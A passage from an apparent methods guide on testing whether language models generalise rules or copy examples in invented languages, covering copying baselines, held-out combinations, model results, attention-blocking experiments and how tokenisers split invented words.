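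The four-label language is small enough to try all 24 arrangements. Eight of them, a third, score 0.70, the same as the original, and the rest score 0.27 or −0.97. The original's z-score is about 1, so four labels are too few to show that a language has structure, even when its rules are obvious to a reader. A z-score also tends to grow with the number of labels, and it is on a different scale from the correlation. The z-score of 7.13 for the vocabulary with *ginupepi* after the game therefore cannot be compared with a structure score of 0.85 in the GPT-3.5 study.

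A researcher can apply the same test to a model's answers by shuffling its new labels among the new scenes. A good result shows that the answers depend on the meanings, but a model that copied labels from similar scenes would also pass. To rule out copying, the researcher needs a baseline that only copies. A short program can provide this by giving each new scene the label of the known scene with the smallest semantic difference. The researcher scores the program's answers in the same way as the model's.

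In the worked example, two known scenes are equally close to the missing one. If the program picks between them at random, its expected score is 0.02, the average of 0.33 and −0.29. If it always picks the one with the same shape, it scores 0.33. A model's score of 0.35 would be far above the first baseline but only slightly above the second, so the researcher has to report how the program breaks ties. The researcher also has to run the baseline separately for each language, because copying alone scores higher in more structured ones. Galke and colleagues report no such baseline for GPT-3.5.

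## Choosing items that separate copying from rule use

Besides using a copying baseline after the model has answered, researchers can address copying beforehand by asking only for labels that a model would get wrong by copying.

On many questions, copying and rule use both give the right answer, so accuracy doesn't show which one the model used. For example, GPT-3.5 may have built *fas-huif* from its parts or copied it from a nearby angle, because *-huif* covers several directions.

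Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, work through a smaller case. A learner sees coloured shapes with the names *dax* and *fep*, then has to name a green circle. Colour decides the name, but whether the question reveals the learner's strategy depends on the examples:

| Examples | Answer by rule | Answer by similarity |
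|---|---|---|
| green diamond *dax*, purple circle *fep* | unclear, since colour or shape could be the rule | tie |
| green diamond *dax*, purple diamond *fep* | *dax* | *dax* |
| green diamond *dax*, purple diamond *fep*, purple circle *fep* | *dax* | tie |

With the two diamonds, both strategies give *dax* for the green circle, so the question cannot separate them. Once the purple circle is added, a diamond and a circle are both *fep*, so shape cannot decide the name, and a learner with a rule still answers *dax*. A learner who goes by similarity has no clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with a *dax* and its shape with a *fep*.

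Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on similarity as the drop in accuracy when they add the purple circle to the two diamonds. The drop is 1 − 1 = 0 for a learner who always uses the rule, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for one who goes by similarity and breaks ties at random.

The first row is useful as a control. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave a language model with 70 billion weights a prompt of this kind, in which a red triangle was *hib* and a blue square was *fep*, and asked about a blue triangle. The model tended to go by colour, although nothing in the prompt favoured colour over shape. Because such a preference produces the same answers as a colour rule, Chan and colleagues counted only the increase in colour-based answers after they added a red square that was also *hib*, which ruled out shape.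 By this measure the model used rules some of the time, and a model with one billion weights hardly used them.

When a test item is equally similar to examples with two different labels, answers based on similarity also look like guesses. To distinguish guessing from the use of similarity, Chan and colleagues added a third, irrelevant label to the examples in their experiments with small networks. A network that guesses will sometimes choose this label, while one that goes by similarity will divide its answers between the other two.

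### Holding out combinations

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) formally defines a test with new combinations. Each item consists of some parts and the rule that combines them. No test item may appear in training, but training must include every part and every rule. *COGS* (2020), a benchmark of sentence interpretation, applies this condition strictly, so its test combinations never occur in training. In a prompt test, the examples in the prompt take the place of the training data.

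With four shapes and four directions, a researcher can meet the condition by holding out one diagonal of the grid:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | ask | show | show | show |
| Shape 2 | show | ask | show | show |
| Shape 3 | show | show | ask | show |
| Shape 4 | show | show | show | ask |

The prompt then has 12 examples, with each shape and each direction in three of them. If all 16 labels differ, copying any whole label from the prompt gives a wrong answer. The wrong answers also show whether the model copied from a scene with the same shape or one with the same direction. The four directions need four different endings, or the problem with *fas-huif* returns.

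Equal numbers matter because language models are sensitive to how often things occur. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists known tendencies of models to favour the most common answer in the examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and tokens that are common in general, and to copy words from the examples instead of learning the task. If most labels ended in *-a*, a model that always wrote *-a* would seem to follow the rule on some questions and to copy on others.

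Kouwenhoven and colleagues balanced their naming game by picking 15 of the 27 meanings at random as examples, on the condition that each shape, colour and amount occurred five times. Pairs of values are harder to balance because 15 examples don't divide evenly among the nine pairs of, for instance, colour and amount.

A researcher can also turn a known item into a generalisation question by removing its line from the prompt before testing the model on it, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did in their final test. Doing this with the languages that Galke and colleagues used would give up to 23 generalisation questions per language. Each would have an official label to score against, which their 13 new scenes lack.

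After removing a line from the prompt, the researcher has to check what remains. If that line was the only example of an angle, the prompt no longer contains the ending for that angle. If another meaning has the same label, as with *ginupepi*, the model can still copy the answer from the prompt.

### A task with two competing answers

In the three-example test with *dax* and *fep*, a learner who goes by similarity is still right half the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying the closest example gives a particular wrong answer. A shortened prompt of this kind could be:

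```
old miv = miv-ka
new tarb = tarb-esh
here polk = polk-ri
there snem = snem-tu
old here drov = drov-ka-ri
old there lusk = lusk-ka-tu
new here fim = fim-esh-ri
new there gral =
```

The first four lines define an ending for each attribute value. The next three show three of the four possible combinations, and in the last line the model must produce the fourth on a new stem, *gral*. The rule gives *-esh* for *new* and *-tu* for *there*, so the right answer is *gral-esh-tu*. Copying the endings of the closest example, *fim-esh-ri*, which has the same first attribute, gives *gral-esh-ri*. The model cannot copy a whole word, because *gral* occurs nowhere else.

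The real prompts have two lines of each kind with different stems, which makes 14 examples, in random order. Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two answers:

```
margin  = ln(probability of rule answer) - ln(probability of copied answer)

P(copy) = probability of copied answer
          / (probability of copied answer + probability of rule answer)
        = 1 / (1 + e^margin)
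```

Suppose a model gives the rule answer, *gral-esh-tu*, a probability of 0.02 and the copied answer, *gral-esh-ri*, 0.06. The margin is ln(0.02/0.06), or −1.10, and P(copy) is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. The margin is in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 2.7. A positive margin, or a P(copy) below 0.5, means that the rule answer is more probable than the copy.

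P(copy) doesn't show which answers receive the other 0.92 of the probability. Yang and colleagues therefore also report how often the rule answer is the most probable of the four possible pairs of endings (25% by chance), and how often the model writes the rule answer when it has no candidates to choose from.

### Results for 17 models

Yang and colleagues tested 17 models with public weights, from 410 million to 13 billion of them, on 320 prompts each. Six models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70 and eight had 0.30 or less, with three in between. Seven of the models show the range:

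| Model | P(copy) | Rule answer ranks first | Writes rule answer | Writes copied answer | Writes another shown pair of endings | Writes one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% | 16% | 33% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.75 | 5% | 1% | 19% | 42% | 38% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% | 3% | 63% |
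| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% | 3% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia-12B mostly favoured the copied answer and Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, favoured the rule answer. The Pythia models also did much worse than chance. Random guessing would rank the rule answer first in about a quarter of prompts, but Pythia-12B did so in only 7%, so something in the prompt was steering it towards a wrong answer.

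When Pythia-1.4B wrote freely, it copied the endings of a different combination in the prompt in 42% of cases and those of the closest example in only 19%. P(copy) compares only two answers, so it misses copying from other combinations.

A high rank did not guarantee a correct written answer, either. OLMo-2-7B ranked the rule answer first in 69% of prompts but wrote it in only 30%. In most of the others, it wrote a single ending, as in eight of the 14 example lines.

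Qwen3-8B ranked the rule answer first every time, so the task is too easy to separate it from stronger models. The task is also easier than learning one of the GPT-3.5 study's languages, because the prompt includes single-attribute lines that give the meaning of each ending, whereas a learner of those languages has to discover the parts by comparing whole labels. Yang and colleagues tried several variants of the prompt, and both Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-2-7B ranked the rule answer first at least 45% of the time in all of them except the one without single-attribute lines. In the standard version, the models also had to combine only two endings, and the rule had no exceptions.

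### Finding out which words the answer depends on

Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to a language model's next prediction. Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer to selected words while leaving those words in the prompt. A change in the margin shows that the model was using those words.

In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the second ending of the closest example (*-ri* in the prompt above) moved the average margin from −2.1 to +2.6, making the rule answer more probable than the copied one. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the requested value in the question (*there*) moved the average margin from +8.9 to −1.5, making the copied answer more probable. Blocking unrelated lines changed the average margin by less than 0.3 in every model tested.

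The other models followed the same pattern. In the Pythia models, the closest ending had about twice the effect of the requested value, whereas in models with a low P(copy), the requested value had several times the effect of the closest ending. The test predicted which effect would be larger in nine models, and all nine predictions held on 320 new prompts.

Deleting the two lines of the closest example gave similar results. The margin rose by 3.30 in Pythia-2.8B, enough to make the rule answer the more probable one, and fell by 0.19 in Qwen3-8B. Deleting two unrelated lines changed Pythia-2.8B's margin by only 0.05.

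The copied ending appears in the closest example and is also the more frequent one. With two lines of each kind, *-ri* appears in six lines and *-tu* in four. Deleting the closest example leaves four of each, so a model that tends to produce the more frequent ending would respond to the deletion in much the same way as one that copies the closest example.

Two more lines for *old there* would bring *-tu* up to six while keeping the closest example. Chan and colleagues also made the labels equally frequent in their test with small networks, by showing one example twice as often. Their results were the same without this step, but that may not hold for Pythia.

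Numerical precision also affects these measurements. For Pythia-12B, the effect of the closest ending was larger than that of the requested value by 3.7 nats with 16-bit numbers and 1.9 nats with 32-bit numbers. The choice of precision never changed which effect was larger, but it can nearly double the apparent difference.

### The order in which the abilities appear

The developers of OLMo-2-7B released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Yang and colleagues ran the task on these to find out when each ability appeared:

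| Training text so far (tokens) | What changes |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | begins 85% of its answers with the right stem |
| 76 billion | gives the right ending for the first attribute 70% of the time |
| 224 billion | writes half of the combinations that are in the prompt |
| 338 billion | gives the right ending for the second attribute 70% of the time |
| 336–630 billion | the requested value overtakes the closest ending in the blocking test |
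| 1,464 billion | ranks the rule answer first more often than chance |
| 3,586 billion | writes the rule answer in 15% of prompts |

Except for the blocking result, the dates are approximate because they are the points where a fitted curve crosses a threshold. On new prompts, the ranking rose above chance at 1,790 billion tokens instead of 1,464 billion. Written rule answers come last even though their threshold is the lowest in the table.

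Accuracy is misleading between 630 and 1,464 billion tokens. It stays at or below chance, but the margin already depends more on the requested value than on the closest ending. A wrong answer at 1,000 billion tokens can therefore have a different cause from one at 200 billion.

Not every model follows this order. Yang and colleagues tracked 17 models through training, seven of which ended above chance. OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Comma-v0.1-1T met all six of their criteria for the order. In an older OLMo model, accuracy rose above chance while the two blocking effects were still switching order.

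The order also did not hold when Yang and colleagues replaced the endings with arbitrary codes. OLMo-2-7B then ranked the rule answer above chance at 143 billion tokens, but could not reliably write the combinations in the prompt until 815 billion. The order in the table may therefore reflect learning to handle word endings more than learning to use rules.

### Why less copying did not produce rule use

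Two of Yang and colleagues' experiments provide evidence against the idea that a copying model has the rule answer available but gives the copied one more weight, though neither is conclusive. If the idea were correct, stopping the copying would be enough to make the model give the rule answer.

In the first, they ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the requested value, such as *here* and *there*. They took the model's internal state at that word in one run and inserted it into the other, to see whether the answer would change to match the inserted value. When the new target was a combination from the prompt, the Pythia models wrote it in 59–69% of cases. When it was the missing combination, they wrote it in at most 8%, compared with 91% for Qwen3-8B. The Pythia models could evidently use the requested value to choose between combinations they had seen, but could rarely produce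 a new one.

In the other experiment, Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-360M, a small model that copies, and penalised it for attending to the closest ending. They applied the penalty to the ten attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) that had contributed most to the copied answer. These heads' attention to the ending fell from over 0.3 to under 0.01. P(copy) ended at 0.56 and 0.57 in two runs, and the model still never wrote the rule answer.

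P(copy) can fall without the rule answer becoming more likely. In the earlier calculation, cutting the probability of *gral-esh-ri* from 0.06 to 0.02 lowers P(copy) from 0.75 to 0.50, but the probability of *gral-esh-tu* stays at 0.02. The penalty did not stop copying completely. Blocking the closest ending still had more effect than blocking the requested value, so information about that ending must have reached the answer through other heads. The experiment shows that suppressing the main copying heads is not enough, but it does not show that the rule answer was absent.

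The larger SmolLM2-1.7B did learn to use the rule when Yang and colleagues replaced 3% of its training text with synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations of them. After a billion tokens, its P(copy) was 0.006 and it wrote the rule answer in 99.4% of prompts. Ordinary passages that define a term and use it later left the rule-answer rate at about 1%.

In the 360M model, the synthetic documents worked about as well when every combination their questions required had already appeared on another stem. The model therefore benefited from practice in answering questions from definitions and did not need to rehearse missing combinations.

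The models learned a narrow skill. Similar training brought five larger models to between 91% and 100% on the endings task, but did not consistently improve their results on other tests of combination. Conversely, exercises in following definitions, drawn from rewritten web documents, raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on a question-sorting task with made-up category names, but did not change its answers on the endings task. A good score on invented endings is therefore weak evidence that a model will combine other things in a prompt.

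### Checking for leaks from prior knowledge

Holding out a combination doesn't rule out memorisation if the model learned the answer in training. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) found that models rely on prior knowledge of a language whenever they can, even if the puzzle contains everything they need. In a puzzle about the Greek alphabet, one model answer marked the stressed syllable of a word, although none of the examples showed stress.

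*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports a related effect in tests of compositional generalisation. When the researchers replaced familiar words with words absent from the pretraining data, scores dropped sharply for pretrained models but not for models without pretraining. Familiarity with the words had probably inflated the original scores, though new words may also be harder for a model to process.

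Yang and colleagues avoid this by drawing new stems, endings and definitions for every prompt. Their generator can make 36 × 9 × 22 = 7,128 different stems and can assign four of its 30 endings to four attribute values in 657,720 ways. Associating *many* with a particular ending doesn't help a model. If a model favours one ending, that ending will belong to the rule answer in some prompts and to the copied answer in others, so the preference should average out.

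The version with arbitrary codes tests whether the results depend on the endings looking like parts of words. It has no stems and replaces the endings with two-character symbols. Six models ranked in the same order from most to least copying in both versions, but P(copy) fell from 0.75 with endings to 0.55 with codes in Pythia-1.4B, and from 0.73 to 0.38 in Pythia-2.8B. Pythia-2.8B therefore favours the copied answer with endings and the rule answer with codes, so its preference in one version cannot be assumed to hold in the other.

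Yang and colleagues also built a version from Southern Quechua, whose nouns take one ending for the possessor and another for the case. Because these endings are real, a model could have learned them in training. To check, the researchers removed all the examples, leaving only the question and a heading that named the language. The models chose the right form out of four in 21–31% of cases, where chance is 25%, and none wrote a correct form on any of the 320 prompts. OLMo-2-13B's 31% was slightly above chance (95% interval 26% to 37%), so the researchers excluded that model when they compared the models' order in Quechua.

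The same check takes little effort with an invented language. The researcher deletes the examples, keeps the attribute names and any instruction, and asks every question again. If the model chooses correctly more often than chance, it can infer the answer from the names or the form of the labels. A second run with examples of unrelated attribute values shows whether the model can guess from the general look of the words. In the Quechua version, the model scored 22–29% on this second run, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

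## How invented words are split into tokens

The form of the labels can affect the result, as it did when Yang and colleagues replaced word endings with codes. It also determines how the labels split into tokens. A program called a tokeniser splits the prompt before the model processes it, and it may not split an invented word at the boundaries between its parts.

### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

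Many language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. Before training a model, developers run the method on a large sample of text. It starts with single characters or bytes, counts how often each adjacent pair occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, uses 50,000 of these merges.

Suppose, for example, that the text contains *rest* and *has* three times each, and *must*, *lost*, *was*, *ten* and *pen* twice each. The most frequent pair is *s* and *t*, with seven occurrences, so the first merge creates the token *st*. The next two merges create *as* (five occurrences) and *en* (four). Suppose the developers stop there, since no other pair occurs more than three times.

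To split a new word, the tokeniser starts from its letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. Here it does this to two invented words, *fasti* and *fasen*:

| Step | fasti | fasen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | f · a · s · t · i | f · a · s · e · n |
| Join *s* and *t* | f · a · st · i | no change |
| Join *a* and *s* | no change | f · as · e · n |
| Join *e* and *n* | no change | f · as · en |

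Suppose that *fas* stands for shape 1, while *-ti* and *-en* stand for two directions. A person who reads *fasti* and *fasen* notices the common stem at once. The model receives two token sequences that share only the first token, *f*, because the *s* of the stem in *fasti* has merged with the *t* of the ending. Models learn something about which letters their tokens contain, so a model may still recognise the stem, but this takes an extra step that would be unnecessary if the model received individual letters.

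### Spaces, hyphens and quotation marks

GPT-2's tokeniser splits the text into chunks before it merges anything, and no merge crosses a chunk boundary. A chunk is a run of letters, digits or punctuation marks, with or without one space in front. Common words therefore usually have a token that begins with a space.

The next table applies this rule to the small tokeniser, with an added merge that joins a space to a following *f*. GPT-2 also has this merge. The sign ␣ stands for a space.

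| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| fasen | f · as · en |
| ␣fasen | ␣f · as · en |
| "fasen" | " · f · as · en · " |
| fasti | f · a · st · i |
| fas-en | f · as · - · en |
| fas-ti | f · as · - · t · i |

The hyphen has the largest effect. It keeps *s* and *t* in separate chunks, so *fas* has the same two tokens in both words. GPT-4's tokeniser instead puts a hyphen in the same chunk as the letters after it, but this also keeps the stem apart from the ending.

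A space or quotation mark before a label changes the label's first token. This is harmless if every line has the same format, but the format is easy to break by accident. If the examples read "word: fasen", each label begins with the token ␣f. If the last line ends with a space after the colon, the model has to start its answer with a plain *f*, unlike any of the examples. Ending the prompt at the colon avoids this.

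Single quotation marks can also make the tokeniser split a stem. GPT-2's rule separates English contractions such as *'s* and *'m*, so if a line begins with *'smut-tkk'* in single quotes, the tokeniser cuts off *'s* and leaves *mut*. It doesn't do this to *'wef-ks'*, a label of the same form. With double quotes, both stems stay whole.

### Did GPT-3.5 receive single letters?

*What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* makes two claims about tokenisation. The first is that OpenAI's tokeniser split the invented words into one token per character. If so, no token could contain both the end of a stem and the start of an ending, and the problem with *fasti* would not arise.

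The labels can't all have been split into single characters. Byte-pair encoding leaves a word in single characters only if no two neighbouring letters are a pair in the merge list. The model in the study, text-davinci-003, used GPT-2's merges with some extra tokens for runs of spaces. The first twenty merges in that list include *it* and *an*, so *kite* and *wangsuus* must each contain at least one longer token. *Kite* is also an ordinary English word, as are *weft*, a label in the unstructured language S1, and *smut*, a stem in S5.

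Single-letter endings such as the *-a* in *muif-a* fit the claim, because the hyphen isolates them. The claim is also more plausible for an ending like *-tkk*, since English seldom puts those letters together, but confirming it requires running the tokeniser. The tokeniser is still public, so anyone can check all 230 labels.

The hyphens may matter more to the study's main result. All the labels that Galke and colleagues print for the structured languages B4 and S5 have a hyphen between stem and ending, so the tokeniser separates the two parts before the model processes them. The labels they print for B2, which has less structure, include *wangsus*, *wangsu* and *gntsi*, which have no hyphen. The hyphens could have helped GPT-3.5, but they can't explain the whole trend, because some labels in the unstructured language B1, such as *wak-ta* and *ha-ia*, also have them.

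### What a high memorisation score leaves open

A model can copy a label's tokens without identifying where the stem ends. The fact that GPT-3.5 made few errors on the memorisation test therefore doesn't prove the second claim, that tokenisation can't have been a problem.

Suppose a prompt for the small tokeniser contains three labels, with *mel* as the stem for shape 2:

```
fasen   f · as · en
melen   m · e · l · en
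melti   m · e · l · t · i
```

The rule gives *fasti* for the missing combination. A model that takes the stem from *fasen* and the ending from *melti* would write f · as · t · i. This spells the word correctly, but the tokeniser would split it as f · a · st · i. In the model's training text, the tokeniser always joined *s* and *t* first, so the token *as* was never followed by *t* within a word. The model may therefore give the correct continuation a low probability even though it has identified the stem and the ending.

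If *fasti* is in the prompt, the difficulty disappears because the model can copy the tokens f · a · st · i. A model could score 100% on memorisation and still fail to generalise because of its tokeniser. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between memorisation and generalisation in the Pythia models, though tokenisation was not necessarily the cause.

How well a model copies a sequence also depends on how rare its tokens are. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models on sequences of random tokens, such as *Category*, *40*, *ids*, *node*. After some unrelated tokens, the prompt repeated the first three, and the model had to supply *node*. The models could do this with sequences they were very unlikely to have met in training, but they did worse when the sequences contained rarer tokens. A low memorisation score can therefore be a sign of unfamiliar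 tokens. A high score suggests that the model can handle the tokens as units, but building new words requires more than that.

*UNVEILING* (2025) gives more direct evidence that word boundaries matter. It examined how language models solve linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which contestants work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. Scores tended to be lower on puzzles with more complex word structure, with correlations as strong as −0.44. When the researchers split the words into their meaningful parts beforehand, the models solved more puzzles. The split gives away part of the solution, so some of the gain would probably appear with any tokeniser.

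### One grammar in three alphabets

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of tokens matters when their boundaries are never in doubt. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a grammar. The strings have no meanings, so the model only has to learn which sequences are allowed.

The study combined two grammars with three alphabets to make six languages. One alphabet consisted of the digits 1 to 9, another of the letters *a* to *i*, and the third of under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but barely occur in its training text. Each symbol was one token, so the tokeniser could not split a symbol or join it to its neighbour.

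The first grammar builds strings in layers. At the bottom are three small units, each with two equally likely forms:

| Unit | In digits | In letters |
|---|---|---|
| A10 | 3 1 or 1 2 3 | c a or a b c |
| A11 | 6 5 or 6 4 5 | f e or f d e |
| A12 | 9 8 7 or 8 7 | i h g or h g |

Higher rules arrange these units in groups of three and then arrange the groups, which gives strings of about 50 symbols. The second grammar adds a link between distant positions. In its digit version, a 5 at a certain point in the middle requires the string to end in 1, and a 7 there requires it to end in 3.

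Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion weights, none of them trained to follow instructions. They taught each model in two ways. For in-context learning, they put example strings in the prompt, separated by a mark such as a semicolon, with no instruction. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the same strings for up to 50 rounds, which changed its weights. They varied the number of examples from 1 to 1,024, as far as each model's limit on prompt length allowed, and ran every experiment three times with different samples.

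#### Valid strings against near misses

What a model had learned was measured by comparing its loss on valid strings with its loss on near misses. Loss is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a string, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If the last token's probability is 0.05 instead, the loss rises to 1.27.

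A near miss is an invalid string made by randomly adding, deleting or replacing one symbol in a valid string. For example, changing 6 5 3 1 8 7 to 6 5 3 2 8 7 breaks the first grammar, because a 2 can only follow a 1. The researchers used a parser, a program that checks strings against the grammar, to confirm that every near miss was invalid.

The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen near miss. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Loss on valid strings alone would be misleading, because a model can lower it by learning that the language consists of digits in roughly this arrangement, without learning the exact rules. When Ghosh and colleagues added examples, loss fell on both valid strings and near misses.

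With enough examples (512, for instance), fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99 on the digit version of the first grammar. In-context learning varied much more between models:

| Model family | Fine-tuning, average AUC | In-context learning, average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Opt | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
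| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The fine-tuning averages include runs with up to 1,024 examples, while those for in-context learning stop at 32, so the two columns can't be compared fairly. The spread within each column is more informative, at 0.05 for fine-tuning and 0.19 for in-context learning. Neither model size nor age explains the spread, since Mistral-7B did better than Mistral-12B, and Llama-2-7B did better than the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

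Fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning with the same number of examples, although the results were close for Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Repeating the same examples in the prompt made in-context learning worse. The long-context models were given up to 1,536 examples, or about 77,000 tokens, but at some point within that range they stopped improving.

The advantage of fine-tuning disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar after teaching it. They altered between one and five rules, and the first change turned 1 2 3 into 1 3 2. Both methods then performed about equally, and they did well only on the language with one altered rule. The same strings also tended to be hard for both methods. The correlation between their losses was positive but below 0.8, and it usually fell as the number of examples grew.

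#### What the alphabet changed

Changing the alphabet made more difference than changing the grammar, and it affected in-context learning more than fine-tuning. In Qwen-2.5-7B, in-context learning was worst with the under-trained tokens, while fine-tuning was better in all six languages and varied less between them. Ghosh and colleagues show this comparison only as curves, without an AUC for each alphabet, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They suggest that in-context learning depends on what a model has already learned about the tokens, whereas fine-tuning can adjust the weights to suit new ones.

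Token order may also explain part of the difference. Several units of the first grammar follow a familiar order, such as 1 2 3, 9 8 7 and *a b c*. A model that has already learned to count or recite the alphabet can predict these more easily, and it will assign a low probability to a near miss such as 1 2 4 before it has learned any grammar. Under-trained tokens have no familiar order. The second grammar has fewer such runs (its units include 2 9 3 and 1 8 6 2), so it is a better test of familiarity with the tokens themselves.

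The result means that two invented languages with the same rules can differ in difficulty just because one has rarer tokens. The experiment did not test the effect of splitting words in the wrong place, because every symbol was a single token. It also did not require the models to connect a form with a meaning, which the two-part test does.

### Invented words in other experiments

Researchers who adapt Berko's wug test for language models usually control how the invented words sound, but this doesn't control how the words are split into tokens. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) changed the first consonant of real words to make 30 invented words in each of four languages, half with two syllables and half with three. But words with the same number of syllables can have different numbers of tokens, and changing one consonant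 can change how the letters after it are split.

An invented word can also consist of familiar tokens. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested which suffix, *-ness* or *-ity*, the model GPT-J would use to form nouns from 200 made-up adjectives such as *pepulative*. The researchers confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the resulting nouns occurred in GPT-J's training text, so the model could not have memorised the whole words, though it could have memorised parts of them. The training text also contained many real adjectives that end in *-ative*, and GPT-J's preference could come from those. This explanation would fit the researchers' conclusion that GPT-J generalises by analogy with stored words.

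*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) compared invented word-like forms with artificial tags. The researchers prepared three sets of 200 word-like forms because they expected different forms to split into different tokens and give different results. With word-like forms, and with tags that had grammatical endings, the models mostly judged more than 80–90% of sentences correctly even when the training text contained no additional examples of the new words. The form of a word can evidently reveal some of its grammar, which is a reason to prefer labels that resemble no real word class.

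Another approach is to make each invented word a single token. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, added 110 new tokens to GPT-2's vocabulary and trained the model on short strings made up of a new token, then X or Y, then A or B. After one round of training, GPT-2 had learned how X and Y affected the last symbol but treated all the new tokens before X alike. By round 20 it distinguished between them. Because the tokens were new, GPT-2 had no prior associations with them. However, it learned by changing its weights, and learning from a prompt may not follow the same stages.

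*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a translation prompt. The researchers gave a reserved token in each model's vocabulary an artificial embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. They placed the token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", began the English translation with "I saw", and measured whether the model was more likely to continue with *a* or *an*. On average over 500 artificial embeddings, changing only the part of the embedding that encodes the relevant sound strongly shifted the choice in all three models.

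This method removes any doubt about how the word splits, but it requires access to the model's internals, and a single-token label has no visible parts to recombine. To test whole labels, a researcher would have to make the stem one new token and the ending another.

Giving a model access to letters doesn't guarantee human-like answers either. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained models to produce a Spanish verb form from two others, such as *pongas* from *pongo* and *ponga*. The models learned an irregular pattern of real verbs. But on 15 invented verbs, with stems that alternated between forms such as *bus-* and *but-*, none generalised like the 107 Spanish speakers in a similar test. So if a model with a standard tokeniser fails on an invented language, the tokeniser is only one possible reason.

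*Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) gave models a root, real or invented, and a list of endings in no particular order, and asked for the complete word. The prompt lists the parts separately, so the model doesn't have to find them. If a model can combine the parts of an invented language in this format but not when it sees only whole labels, it probably has trouble finding the parts.

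### Checking the tokens of a new vocabulary

The first check is to run the complete prompt through the tokeniser of the model under test and print the tokens with visible spaces. A list of bare words is not enough, because the split depends on the characters around each label. The check should also cover the correct answers to the generalisation questions, which are not in the prompt but can have the same problem as *fasti*, and the meanings, since a tokeniser may split 45 and 135 differently.

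The researcher can then mark where each stem ends and count how many labels have a token boundary there. It also helps to count how many token sequences spell the same stem. In the small example, *fas* has one sequence with hyphens and is split in two different ways without them. If the study compares structured with unstructured languages, these counts should be similar across them. Alternatively, the researcher can choose only parts that begin and end at token boundaries, as Yang and colleagues did for their token-aligned Quechua control.

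Some problems show up only when the model answers, so the last check is to repeat the test with a second vocabulary, changing the strings but keeping the meanings, the rules and the order of the examples. Replacing *-ti* with *-mo*, for instance, turns *fasti* into *fasmo*, which the small tokeniser splits as f · as · m · o, with the stem intact. If a model builds *fasmo* correctly but not *fasti*, and does the same across many such pairs, the split is a likely cause.

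Two variants of the same vocabulary are especially useful for the languages in the GPT-3.5 study. One removes the hyphens from B4 and S5, which shows how much the model relied on them. The other puts a space between all the letters of every label so that each letter becomes a separate token, as Galke and colleagues believed was already the case. Spacing out the letters may also affect the model in ways unrelated to tokenisation, so the unstructured languages need the same spacing. If the link between structure and generalisation remains after both changes, tokenisation is unlikely to have caused it.

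## Wording, format and order of the prompt

After choosing the labels, a researcher has to decide whether the prompt should explain the task, how to lay out the pairs, how many to include and in what order. Any of these choices can change a model's answers even though the artificial language stays the same.

### A bare list and a "language learner"

Galke and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a list and nothing else. A reconstruction from their description, with labels from the language B4, looks like this (the field names and punctuation are guesses):

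```
{"shape": 3, "angle": 135, "word": "muif-e"}
{"shape": 4, "angle": 225, "word": "fak-huif"}
...
{"shape": 1, "angle": 225, "word": "
```

For the naming game in *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven and colleagues used a similar list but put a system prompt before it, which is a message that sets up a chat model before the user's first message. It begins "You are a language learner who has to learn an artificial language". It then asks the model to complete the vocabulary by "generating a word that describes the last item", and it ends with "Only respond with the word." The list follows as the user's message:

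```
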